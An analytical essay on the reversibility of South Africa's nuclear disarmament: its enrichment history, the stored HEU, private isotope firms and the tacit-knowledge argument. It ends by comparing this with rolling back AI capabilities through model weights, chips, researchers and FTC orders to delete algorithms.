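The government put up with the cost partly because it could not rely on foreign fuel. After Congress restricted nuclear exports in 1978, the United States refused to let South Africa's electricity company ship US-enriched uranium to France to be made into fuel for Koeberg. The dispute lasted until 1984. Enger calls the uncertain supply an "excuse" to continue enrichment at home, but it was also a real problem for a country about to open its first nuclear power station.

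### Closing the plants

The Y-plant stopped on 1 February 1990 because the weapons programme was ending and the plant was uneconomic. The larger Z-plant kept running. It had a theoretical capacity of 300,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment work) a year, at least 15 times that of the Y-plant. It opened in 1984 but made little fuel before 1988, and over the next five years it averaged only half its planned output. Koeberg used 95% of the Z-plant's output.

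Its process was slightly more efficient than the Y-plant's, but it could not compete with foreign suppliers after sanctions ended. The AEC closed it in 1995, then the neighbouring fuel factory in 1996 and the plant that turned uranium into gas in 1998.

De Klerk's 1990 instructions required only the Y-plant to close, so South Africa broke no promise by running the Z-plant under IAEA safeguards for three and a half years. The AEC shut the Z-plant for commercial reasons, which left a later government free to try again if it thought enrichment could be profitable.

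The AEC had also been working on laser enrichment since 1983, using light to act only on uranium molecules containing one isotope. According to Enger, the project made little progress in the 1980s but continued after the AEC had dismantled its other enrichment programmes. Its researchers were therefore probably the last in the state programme to work on enriching uranium. Enger does not say exactly when the project ended, only that South Africa had no commercial enrichment by 2008.

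### The equipment and the report about China

It is unclear where most of the Y-plant's separating units went after the AEC cleaned them out. South Africa's Nuclear Energy Act of 1999 obliged the state to decommission and decontaminate "past strategic nuclear facilities", so the work was evidently unfinished then. The Department of Electricity and Energy's draft *Nuclear Energy Amendment Bill* (2026) keeps this obligation. Some of the infrastructure at Pelindaba has survived, and ASP Isotopes' subsidiary Quantum Leap Energy is refurbishing the part that housed an earlier test bench, a small installation for trying out equipment.

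In 2004 Cirincione mentioned reports that the AEC had secretly sold China equipment from its dismantled nuclear facilities. He did not identify the reports, the equipment or the date, and the claim remains unconfirmed. Even if it is true, the equipment may have been unrelated to enrichment, since the AEC had also closed its fuel factory and its uranium conversion plant. China already had nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to want an enrichment process that South Africa had dropped as too expensive. A secret sale would still be worrying, because it would mean the AEC was willing to sell nuclear equipment without public scrutiny.

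### From uranium to carbon and silicon

The best evidence of how the process survived is ASP Isotopes' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US financial regulators for 2025. ASP Isotopes' main technology came from Klydon, a private South African company. The report describes this technology as the successor to a uranium process that used a "stationary-wall centrifuge" and first appeared in scientific publications in the mid-1970s. The original consumed too much energy to compete, but two decades of development produced a better separating device. Klydon's scientists used it in two plants in Pretoria, which began enriching oxygen in 2015 and silicon in 2018.

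ASP Isotopes, founded in 2021, licensed the process and later bought assets and intellectual property from Klydon. *QLE targets European HALEU supply*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, also describes the technology as derived from South Africa's old aerospace and nuclear programmes.

The people are harder to trace. Medici List's *ASP Isotopes Inc*, a summary of an earlier company filing, names the chief technology officer, Hendrik Strydom, as a co-developer of the process, but this does not show that he worked for the AEC. In its annual report, the company bases its hopes of enriching uranium partly on research that some of its scientists did "prior to joining the company", but it does not name them or their former employers in that passage. Some of them could well have come from the state programme. A researcher who was 25 when the laser work began in 1983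 would be 68 in 2026, and one who joined at 25 in 1993 would be 58.

A private company can also acquire state knowledge legally. The Nuclear Energy Act allows Necsa, with the minister's written permission, to sell the right to use any "information, expertise, process or technology" it has developed. It is unclear whether Klydon acquired anything this way or started from the published work.

ASP Isotopes began commercial production at two plants using the gas process in the first half of 2025. One enriches carbon-14, a tracer used in developing drugs, and the other began with silicon-28 for advanced computer chips. A third plant uses lasers to enrich ytterbium-176, which other firms can use to make a cancer treatment. When the company filed its report in April 2026, it had not sold any enriched isotopes, but it planned to make its first shipments later that year. It had 271 employees at the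 end of 2025, 21 of them in research and development.

Quantum Leap Energy also hopes to produce lithium-6 for fusion reactors. South Africa's weapons programme had worked on separating the same isotope because it can be used to make tritium for more advanced bombs. In the mid-1980s the government redirected that research to lithium-7, which has several peaceful uses. Separating either isotope takes much the same skill, so it is hard to judge what the staff could do from which one they produced.

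The state watches these plants much more closely than it watched Tradefin, the firm that made enrichment equipment for Libya. ASP Isotopes reports that the South African non-proliferation council regularly inspects its isotope plants and screens employees and visitors. IAEA inspectors can come at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice. The company protects its enrichment technology with trade secrets rather than patents, because patent applications need ministerial approval and might reveal too much. Secrecy makes the technology harder to copy, but it also means a small group of people again holds much of the knowledge.

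### The plan with TerraPower

The proposed plant at Pelindaba would make high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. TerraPower, an American company developing a new type of reactor, wants it as fuel. In April 2024 TerraPower and ASP Isotopes agreed to develop a design and a financing plan for a plant. In May 2025 TerraPower signed a loan agreement and two supply contracts. One contract covers the first fuel for its reactor in Wyoming, and the other covers up to 150 tonnes of HALEU between 2028 and 2037.

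TerraPower would pay out 20 million dollars under the loan only after ASP Isotopes had met certain conditions, including obtaining all the licences it needs to enrich uranium in South Africa. ASP Isotopes estimates that a plant using its laser process would cost under 100 million dollars, against more than 800 million for a centrifuge plant. In the same report it estimates the saving at about 75%, although those two figures imply at least 87%. The company had never enriched uranium when it made these rough estimates.

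In April 2026 the company still had no permission to test its technology on uranium beyond the work covered by its February services contract with Necsa. In July the energy ministry allowed Quantum Leap Energy to acquire, possess, use and transport source material (unenriched uranium), along with nuclear equipment and technology, to advance enrichment work at Pelindaba. In October the company and Necsa signed a binding agreement for a joint venture. Quantum Leap Energy would own about 80% and run the operations, while Necsa would own the rest, provide access to the site and help with licensing and safeguards.

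Quantum Leap Energy can therefore hold uranium and prepare to enrich it, but World Nuclear News mentions no licence to operate a commercial plant. Discussions with other authorities had only begun. The company expects construction to take about 30 months. Even if work had started on the day of the October announcement, the plant would not be finished until April 2029, but deliveries under the longer supply contract are due to start in 2028.

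It is also unclear which process the plant would use. The outline terms of October 2024 specified the gas process inherited from Klydon, but the annual report for 2025 presents lasers as the best way to make HALEU. According to ASP Isotopes, the gas process works very efficiently with molecules lighter than 100 atomic mass units, but a molecule of the uranium gas used in enrichment weighs about 350. The company's lasers act on atoms in a metal vapour, whereas the AEC's laser programme worked with molecules. If the company chooses lasers, the plant would use neither of the methods that the state developed, although some of its staff may have learned their skills by working on those methods.

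### Government policy on enrichment

South Africa never gave up the right to enrich uranium. The 1999 Act let Necsa do so with official permission, four years after the Z-plant closed. In 2008 Enger reported that the government planned a new enrichment plant and wanted to bring all the stages of making reactor fuel back to South Africa, but no such plant followed. In 2012 Zuma insisted that the country could enrich to any level for peaceful purposes, although it was not enriching uranium at the time.

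The current government is more ambitious. The cabinet has revived South Africa's own reactor design, the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, and moved the company developing it to Necsa. Energy Minister Kgosientsho Ramokgopa said the decision would help the country take its "rightful place" as a major player in the nuclear fuel cycle, according to World Nuclear News' *South Africa lifts PBMR from care and maintenance*. In *Africa Energy Indaba*, a March 2026 speech promoting small reactors, he said, "We must move from exporting raw material to exporting expertise." The government had looked into enrichment in the 1960s partly for the same reason, to earn more from its uranium exports.

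The draft law of May 2026 would keep Necsa's power to enrich uranium, subject to written permission from the state. It would also set up a national register of people authorised to carry out nuclear activities. The Act would define technology for the first time, to include technical data and assistance, and add it to the goods the state can control. This might close one of the gaps that frustrated prosecutors in the Libyan case. The change would come more than twenty years after the raid on Tradefin, at a time when the government is also helping a private company use nuclear know-how.

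### What the revival shows

The commercial revival is good evidence that South Africa's enrichment skill outlasted its plants. Klydon built two working isotope plants long after the AEC closed the Z-plant, using a process derived from the state's own. In the October announcement, Quantum Leap Energy's chief executive, Ryno Pretorius, said that no other partner could match Necsa's site, infrastructure and expertise. He was promoting a joint venture, so this was partly salesmanship, but his company would have had less reason to give Necsa a fifth of the business if it had thought it could start from nothing.

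But this does not show that the original capability survived intact. Enriching silicon does not prove that a company can enrich uranium, which ASP Isotopes had not tried to do. Klydon's device took two decades to develop, and early work on the process had been in print since the 1970s, so some of the surviving knowledge may have come from published work rather than from AEC staff. The Y-plant's operators had learned to manage problems peculiar to that plant, and a new laser plant would have different ones. South Africa seems to have kept people who could develop new enrichment technology but lost the teams and equipment that had enriched uranium on an industrial scale.

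The revival does not suggest that the government wants weapons, either. The NPT permits enrichment for peaceful purposes, and the Pelindaba plant would have an American customer and IAEA inspectors. The inspectors would make it more like the Z-plant in its last years than the Y-plant. A government secretly planning a bomb would be unlikely to invite a company listed on an American stock exchange to own most of the plant.

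The treaty permits the plant, but the plant would still give South Africa more capability than it has now. About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. An enrichment plant has to remove about 135 of the other 139 to raise that share to one in five, but only about four more to reach weapon grade. HALEU just under the 20% limit is therefore much closer to bomb material than the percentage suggests.

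The planned plant would also be large, making 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year at full capacity. The company expects this to contain between 15.5% and 19.75% uranium-235, which is at least 3,100 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, about three and a half times Cochran's estimate of the Y-plant's lifetime production. Inspectors would have to account for much more enriched uranium than they did in the 1990s, but they could measure it as the plant produced it rather than reconstruct fifteen years of secret operation.

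## How quickly each part could be rebuilt

The people who built South Africa's bombs are mostly around 70 or older. The uranium in the vault at Pelindaba is as usable as it was in 1991, and the private companies that took up the country's enrichment methods opened new plants as recently as 2025. The time needed to rebuild the old capability therefore depends heavily on which of these parts a new programme would have to replace.

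| Part | What South Africa destroyed | What outsiders checked | What survived | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | The shapes of the bomb cores; reactor use later took nearly half the metal | Production, stock and storage | Probably 200 kg or more of fresh HEU enriched to at least 80% | None |
| Devices | All six, and the parts of a seventh | Scrap and serial numbers, afterwards | Some cut-up parts in 1993 | None on the scrap |
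| Test shafts | Both | The filling, as it happened | The site, as a military firing range | None |
| Workshops | Circle's uranium rooms and some test software | The sites, in 1993 and 2004 | Machine tools, and arms factories with related skills | Old machines wear out, but buyers can get better ones |
| Weapons records | Most of the papers | Surviving log books | Policy papers and perhaps computer codes | Lost papers stay lost, but published knowledge grows |
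| People | Nothing, though the teams broke up | Nothing | About 400 former weapons staff at first | Weakens steadily |
| Suppliers | Nothing | Nothing, because South Africa barred the questions | Firms such as Krisch and Tradefin | Old contacts fade and new ones can form |
| Enrichment | Both plants closed | The plants and their output | Skills and a process that private firms adapted | Weakened, then partly restored |
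| Organisation | The link between the AEC and Armscor | Former sites, until 2004 | Armscor, and successors such as Necsa and Denel | Weakens, but a government can build a new one |

South Africa did nothing to remove its weapons builders' knowledge, and inspectors could not have verified it if it had. That knowledge has probably still declined more than any other part of the capability, because the builders have aged. Inspectors checked the uranium most thoroughly, but it is the part that time does not affect.

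### The part that takes longest

Suppose a state has to replace two parts of a programme, and one would take *a* years and the other *b* years. If separate teams can work at the same time, the state needs only the longer of the two periods. If the second job cannot start until the first is finished, it needs both:

work in parallel: time = max(*a*, *b*)

work in sequence: time = *a* + *b*

In a real programme, some jobs can run at the same time and others have to follow one another, so the total time is set by whichever chain of successive jobs takes the longest. Speeding up a job outside that chain doesn't make the programme finish sooner.

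The time needed to produce HEU determined when South Africa could finish its first device. Construction of the Y-plant and approved research on explosives both began in 1971. According to the IAEA, the AEC had completed the device except for its HEU core by the middle of 1977. The plant did not produce enough HEU for a core until the second half of 1979, and the AEC finished the device that November. The hardware had taken about six years and the uranium more than eight.

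Because South Africa kept its HEU, a new programme would not have to repeat the eight-year job of producing it. The slowest part would be replacing something the country destroyed or lost, such as the workshops or the team. Some of that work would have to happen in sequence, because nobody can make cores from the stored ingots without a workshop. Armscor first went through this sequence in about three years, from the start of work on Circle in 1980 to a prototype in December 1982, which was well under half the time the AEC had needed for the first device.

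These are dates from the first programme, not estimates for a second one. Armscor had the AEC's designs for the plant and could ask colleagues 15 kilometres away who had just built a device. A new team would have better machines and computers but few experienced people to ask.

By Albright's figures, the stored uranium would be enough for about four devices of the original design, so a government that wanted more would have to enrich uranium again. The team and the workshops would probably determine how soon South Africa had its first bomb, with enrichment becoming the limit at about the fifth.

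If South Africa diluted its HEU, it would have to enrich uranium again before it could build any bomb. The delay would depend on whether the country had an enrichment plant. In 1995, after the Z-plant closed, a government would have needed years to build one. If the commercial plant planned for Pelindaba is built, a later government could in principle take it over and adapt it, so dilution would add less delay than it would today.

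### The argument that bombs can be uninvented

If HEU no longer limits how quickly weapons could be rebuilt, much depends on how hard it is to replace a team of weapons builders. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his University of Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons would be uninvented, in an important but qualified sense, if design stopped and no new generation learned the work. They were disputing the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge will always exist.

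They argue that designing and making a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook knowledge. People keep tacit knowledge by practising and pass it on by working together. If they stop for long enough, those who have the knowledge retire or die, and their successors have to work it out again. The old drawings would help, but the task would be closer to inventing the weapon than to copying it.

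The evidence that bomb-making needs tacit knowledge comes partly from the Manhattan Project. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

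The two researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The book version of their argument, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, reports that new designers needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". The interviewees had reasons to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and some feared for their jobs. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to trust their programs more.

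Attempts to copy existing bombs provide a third kind of evidence. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its own, slightly longer than the original project. When its chief designer, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, he was asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the bomb, but Britain took five years and produced a different design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still spent several years mastering it.

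This third kind of evidence is weaker than it looks. All these countries also had to produce the material for their bombs, so the published dates don't show how long the design work alone would have taken. Much of the Soviet effort went into building an atomic industry in a country damaged by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, and also that each new nuclear power's first test seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the skill were very hard to acquire without contact with people who had it.

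Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was the one programme that did not have to make its own fissile material. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but relations between the laboratories were poor and few of its people had designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and it had no success until 1955. However, Livermore had deliberately chosen a new approach. If it had been trying to copy a Los Alamos bomb, its failures would be the best evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge.

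Even if weapons work does need tacit knowledge, people can acquire some of it elsewhere. They can learn to handle and machine nuclear materials in the civil nuclear industry, and to work with explosives in conventional arms factories. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that foreign cooperation on nuclear power made South Africa's engineers and technicians more competent even when it did not directly help the weapons programme. The country still has Koeberg, SAFARI-1 and a large arms industry, so some of the skills practised at Circle until 1989 may have stayed in use at half a dozen other places.

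The length of the break needed is also uncertain, but MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest perhaps two generations. South Africa stopped making weapons 37 years ago, so it is probably a little more than halfway through that period. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the analyst Christopher Ford, who thinks weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Ford was describing former nuclear powers in general, and designs as simple as South Africa's are probably easier to relearn.

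### Simple weapons and second attempts

The uninvention argument is weaker for basic weapons than for compact ones. American designers worked on compact weapons that left little room for error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that larger, more basic weapons leave more. They could not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly, and they wrote that South Africa had "to some extent" done so.

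People often cite an American experiment from the 1960s to support this objection. The Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they did it. Their success shows that explicit knowledge can be enough to produce a design on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi would not dispute that. Their argument is mostly about manufacture, and the physicists never had to manufacture anything.

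South Africa is better evidence because it actually built devices. It made the first with a small team, a simple design and no direct experience. The hardware was ready two years before the uranium, so any tacit knowledge the AEC lacked did not delay the device. But South Africa never tested one, so outsiders have only calculations and engineering judgement as grounds for believing the bombs would have worked as intended.

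A second attempt would also be easier than the first. Before 1945 governments did not know whether a bomb was possible, and many scientists doubted it. Later governments could fund a programme knowing that a bomb had already been built. A South African government would know its own predecessors had built one, with about 400 people at a time and equipment that was ordinary even then.

A state can now buy many of the things that early programmes had to build, including computers far more powerful than those at the American laboratories of the 1970s. Iraq bought advanced machines from several Western countries and had plenty of money and a thorough collection of published research, but by 1991 it had neither a bomb nor a settled design. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people. That was only part of the trouble, because Iraq also lost its reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981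 and never managed to enrich uranium on the necessary scale.

The uninvention argument is therefore stronger for a modern arsenal than for a single crude device. In South Africa, the retirement of the old team would probably slow a new programme but still leave the task much easier than it was in 1971. The programme would take longer if the government wanted weapons that its air force was willing to carry.

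### Why the first qualified weapon took until 1987

South Africa's programme changed teams while it was still running, so it offers a rough test of how a new team fares without much of the old team's skill. Armscor took over in 1979 and staffed Circle mainly with its own engineers. Fewer than half of the former AEC weapons staff who answered Buys's survey had moved there. Armscor completed a prototype in December 1982 but had no weapon that met its own safety and reliability requirements until August 1987, almost eight years after the AEC's device. South Africa had taken only slightly longer to build that device from nothing.

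Lost skill doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Armscor doesn't appear to have struggled to repeat what the AEC had already done, and it completed its prototype 19 months after Circle opened. The long wait came afterwards, while Armscor was trying to turn the prototype into a weapon that people could safely store, move and fly. The AEC had never developed the skill to do this, because its device was only meant for an underground test.

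The IAEA reported that the delay was "largely due" to a strict programme of engineering checks. Armscor wanted to show that the weapons would stay safe and secure in storage, during delivery and in a range of possible accidents. This explanation is plausible, because the government was so worried about unauthorised use that it required codes from four politicians to open a vault. But the inspectors based their history on South African documents and interviews with senior staff, who had good reason to prefer an explanation that made them look careful.

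Kelley is less flattering about the programme, writing that a serious safety defect in the mechanical design left it without a usable weapon between 1982 and 1988, which he calls the critical years. He also thinks the scientists, engineers, politicians and armed forces often had conflicting aims. His end date of 1988 is a little late if the IAEA is right about August 1987, but both sources agree that most of the usable weapons came at the very end of the programme.

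The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since strict checks would help engineers find a serious defect, and fixing it would take up much of the programme's time. They differ mainly on whether high standards or a bad design caused the delay. Kelley's account also fits poorly with the idea that the missing physicists were the cause, because he describes the defect as mechanical, and most of Circle's staff were mechanical and aerospace engineers.

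A shortage of uranium may have set the pace for the first device but not for the later ones, although Stumpf wrote that the programme built its devices as fast as the Y-plant could supply HEU. By Albright's estimates, the plant supplied the weapons programme with roughly enough HEU for one core a year after it restarted in 1981. Yet Armscor completed its first qualified weapon in August 1987 and four more by November 1989, as well as the core for a seventh device. Even if one of the five was the 1982 prototype rebuilt, that is more than the plant could have supplied in those 27 months. Some of the uranium must have been produced before the engineers were ready to use it, whereas in 1979 the engineers had been waiting for uranium.

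South Africa may also have been in little hurry. The 1979 device was already enough for an underground demonstration, and officials who expected never to use a weapon could spend years on its safety.

The strict checks and the defect explain most of the delay, and poor organisation probably made both take longer. The handover is only weak evidence for the uninvention argument, because the AEC's scientists were still nearby and some still did theoretical work for the programme. It does show that South Africa needed almost as long to turn a device into an acceptable weapon as to make the device.

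A government could rebuild faster by skipping safety checks. If it wanted only to show it had a bomb, it could accept risks that Armscor would not, and we could infer little from the years between 1982 and 1987 about how long it would take. A government that wanted a reliable arsenal would have to repeat much of the work Armscor did in those years, with few of the people who had done it before.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

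Writers on disarmament have mostly stopped asking whether a state can make rebuilding impossible. Wilton Park (2023), in a paper for a British conference on the subject, found that difficult to imagine because expertise and civil nuclear industries will last for generations. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), also says that a state with enough time and money could always restart a programme if it was willing to endure the international reaction.

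The most influential alternative comes from Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for VERTIC, a research group in London. They treat irreversibility as a scale of how costly and difficult rearming would be. A state that has only taken apart its warheads is near the bottom, while one that has also given up its weapons material and the means of making more is near the top. They suggest that "unarmed" may be a better term for these states than "disarmed".

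In 1993, the IAEA's inspectors compared the cost of restoring a single part with the cost of replacing it. Cliff and colleagues use a broader test that considers the whole state. They argue that irreversibility depends above all on how much weapons-usable material a state has, in finished cores or in other forms, and on whether it can make more. They also consider its plants for assembling warheads and its means of delivering them.

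South Africa does well on some items on the study's list and poorly on others. It has no finished cores or assembly plant, and American inspectors oversaw the destruction of much of its long-range missile programme. It closed its enrichment plants but may soon have a new one. It also kept a few hundred kilograms of HEU, although disposing of all such material is one of the steps the study says are needed to reach the high end of the scale.

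The order of dismantlement also affects how quickly a state could rearm. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that gives up its last weapon and changes its mind a year later. If it had left its nuclear material and enrichment plants until last, it would probably not have finished getting rid of them and could rearm quickly. They therefore recommend dealing with the material and plants first, while some weapons still exist. South Africa closed the Y-plant before it took apart its weapons, as they would advise, but it has never disposed of the HEU.

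The study includes one published figure for rebuilding time, and it comes from North Korea. When North Korea disabled equipment at its Yongbyon nuclear site, the measures were designed to prevent a restart for about a year, which Cliff and colleagues call "hardly an irreversible setback". The figure is useful mainly because negotiators had agreed on a period in advance, which nobody seems to have done for South Africa.

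A long rebuilding time is most useful if other governments notice the attempt early. The warning they get is roughly:

warning time = rebuilding time − time before anyone notices

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction that slows a new programme, and think intelligence agencies might therefore detect it before it succeeded. Keeping the HEU shortens the time South Africa would need to rebuild, but inspectors would soon notice if it moved because the vault has seals and cameras. They do not monitor workshops or small groups of engineers in this way. A government that prepared the workshop and engineers first and moved the uranium last would give much less warning than the monitoring of the vault suggests.

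Cliff and colleagues insist that verification is separate from irreversibility, because inspectors can detect rearmament but cannot stop it. The fear of detection may discourage a state from rearming, but any further restraint has to come from penalties.

Some of the obstacles to rearming are political. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) distinguishes a state's capacity, meaning its materials, expertise and facilities, from its intent to use them. He sees a weapons programme as a large system that lasts only while leaders fund it, institutions recruit for it and people believe the weapons are worth having. In his view, when that support ends, the system breaks down and becomes steadily harder to rebuild. He cites Steven Flank, who studied the South African programme in this way in 1993.

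South Africa stayed disarmed in the years after 1993 because its intent to rebuild the weapons was close to zero, even though its capacity to do so was still high. But intent can change much faster than capacity, and Wilton Park warns that a state's fears and priorities can shift suddenly. If that happened in South Africa, the physical obstacles to rebuilding would matter far more than they have since 1993.

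Ritchie also extends the scale beyond weapons programmes, with limits on civil nuclear power at its far end, because a country with reactors and fuel plants is better placed to rearm than one without them. He does not claim that disarmament requires such limits, and he notes that they would conflict with the NPT right to peaceful nuclear energy. To keep the idea practical, he borrows a distinction between "adequate" irreversibility, which states can work towards, and "total" irreversibility, which they cannot reach.

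Treaties have not settled how much dismantlement is enough. A model convention that Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted to the United Nations in 2007 defined disarmament largely as dismantling and disabling warheads. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, goes further. It requires the verified, irreversible end of a nuclear-armed member's whole weapons programme, including "the elimination or irreversible conversion of all nuclear weapons-related facilities". But it does not specify how long or expensive rebuilding must be before a conversion counts as irreversible, and it protects peaceful nuclear energy, as the NPT does. Kelley pointed out in 2023 that no nuclear-armed state had shown any sign of joining.

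The clause was written for states that still have weapons, so South Africa never had to meet it. If the clause had applied, the sale of Circle and Advena to an arms manufacturer would have been a difficult case. Both sites switched to other work, but their machine tools could have been used for weapons work again with little change.

The writer Jonathan Schell argued that countries without nuclear weapons could still deter one another if each could rebuild quickly, because a country that cheated would soon face rivals with weapons of their own. States might also be more willing to disarm if they knew they could rearm. Cliff and colleagues set out the objections, several of them from the US National Academy of Sciences. Allowing weapons work to continue would provide cover for cheating, and in a crisis every country might race to rearm first. Governments would also have to keep paying skilled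 people to stay ready to build weapons, even though the aim would be never to build them.

South Africa has kept some of this latent capability without adopting Schell's theory. No neighbour has a similar stock of HEU, so South Africa has no obvious rival to deter, and it did not pay its weapons builders to stay ready. *Staying the Course* (Pretorius, 2024) finds that South African policymakers understand irreversibility narrowly, as taking nuclear material out of military use and putting it under international safeguards. South Africa met that standard in 1991. Pretorius argues that it would give up its HEU and its right to enrich uranium only as part of a coordinated move in which the nuclear-armed states disarmed too.

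## What this means for rolling back AI capabilities

Proposals to limit AI often borrow from nuclear arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their means of launching nuclear weapons. But START left both countries with thousands of warheads and the industries that made them. A government that wanted to give up an AI capability altogether would face a problem more like South Africa's, and again some parts of the capability would be much harder to remove than others.

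### The parts of an AI capability

Developers build an advanced AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for months. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that only a few are needed to run the finished model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

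| Part | Can a government destroy it? | Can outsiders check? | Closest South African part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any copy it can find | No, because another copy may exist | Weapon drawings |
| Training code and methods | The files, but not published research | No | Design and manufacturing records |
| Data | A developer's own collection | No | Natural uranium for raw text, records for processed data |
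| Chips | Yes | Mostly, while few companies make them | Enrichment plants |
| People | No | Only partly, through interviews and intelligence | The weapons builders |

Like the HEU in the vault at Pelindaba, weights are the product of the most expensive stage, and whoever has them can use them almost immediately. But the IAEA's uranium balance depended on removed uranium leaving a gap in the accounts. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so no balance could reveal the copy. Armscor's drawings could be copied in the same way, but a drawing is useless without uranium and a workshop.

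According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training, because they spread the model over many chips and save versions of it. Even a tamper-proof log of training might not account for every copy, since the developer has physical access to the chips and could try to extract the weights without leaving a record. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

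A developer can delete its training code too, but other people have published many of the methods behind it. Barnett rates progress in these methods as almost impossible to reverse. Some of the skill of training large models is presumably tacit, as it was in bomb-making, and would slowly fade if everybody stopped, but at present the number of people doing it is growing.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public data collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The tests were fairly easy, and the proportions may be different for large models. Raw text, like the natural uranium that South Africa mined, is so plentiful that destroying one company's stock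 would achieve little. Carefully filtered or specially written data cost far more to produce, but anyone with access can copy the files.

Chips are the closest AI equivalent of enrichment plants. They are expensive, they use a lot of electricity, and only a few factories can make the best ones. *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The largest known centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a standard unit. An inspector can count chips, watch a technician shred them and ask the manufacturer how many it sold.

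The comparison has limits. The Y-plant could do little except enrich uranium, and nobody could have moved it overnight. AI chips can also run existing models and do scientific work, and a lorry can carry hundreds of them. They are therefore somewhat like the machine tools at Circle, which moved to other firms and soon became hard to trace.

The people who can advance AI resemble South Africa's weapons builders, but there are many more of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, whereas Buys counted about 400 people in the weapons programme. Barnett thinks the number is still small enough for outsiders to notice if a government recruited the best of them into a secret project. He adds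 that watching researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. South Africa did not face this problem, because its enrichment plant could not design a better one.

### Orders to delete models

The clearest attempts to remove an AI capability come from consumer law. Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. In January 2021 the FTC voted 5–0 to accept a proposed settlement, which it made final later that year.

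The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had left and the face data it had derived from people who had not consented, as JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains. The company also had to delete every model and algorithm it had developed even partly from such data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group. He noted that the commission had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep their algorithms.

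Everalbum had to submit a compliance report after one year. The FTC told the World Privacy Forum that it would make this report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The main public evidence of the deletion was therefore a statement by the company that had misled its users about deletion. Everalbum faced penalties if it lied, but a report could not prove that no engineer had kept a copy.

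The order also left much of the capability in place. Everalbum, which had by then become Paravision and sold face recognition to businesses and governments, lost its old models but kept its staff and methods. It already had a replacement model, which it said did not use data from the Ever app. In February 2021 it settled a class action over its use of Ever users' photos, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*.

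Later orders followed the same pattern. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected illegally from children. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell other companies that had received the material to do the same. Even an order against a single company may therefore have to address copies held by others.

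These orders suit their purpose, which is to stop a company from profiting from data it had no right to use. A company can hardly sell a face recognition service without revealing that it has a face recognition model. A government worried about a dangerous model has a harder task, because one hidden copy would defeat the order and its owner might never need to reveal it.

### Removing knowledge from a model

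Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest, a technique called unlearning. In South Africa, this would have meant keeping the engineers but erasing what they knew about bombs.

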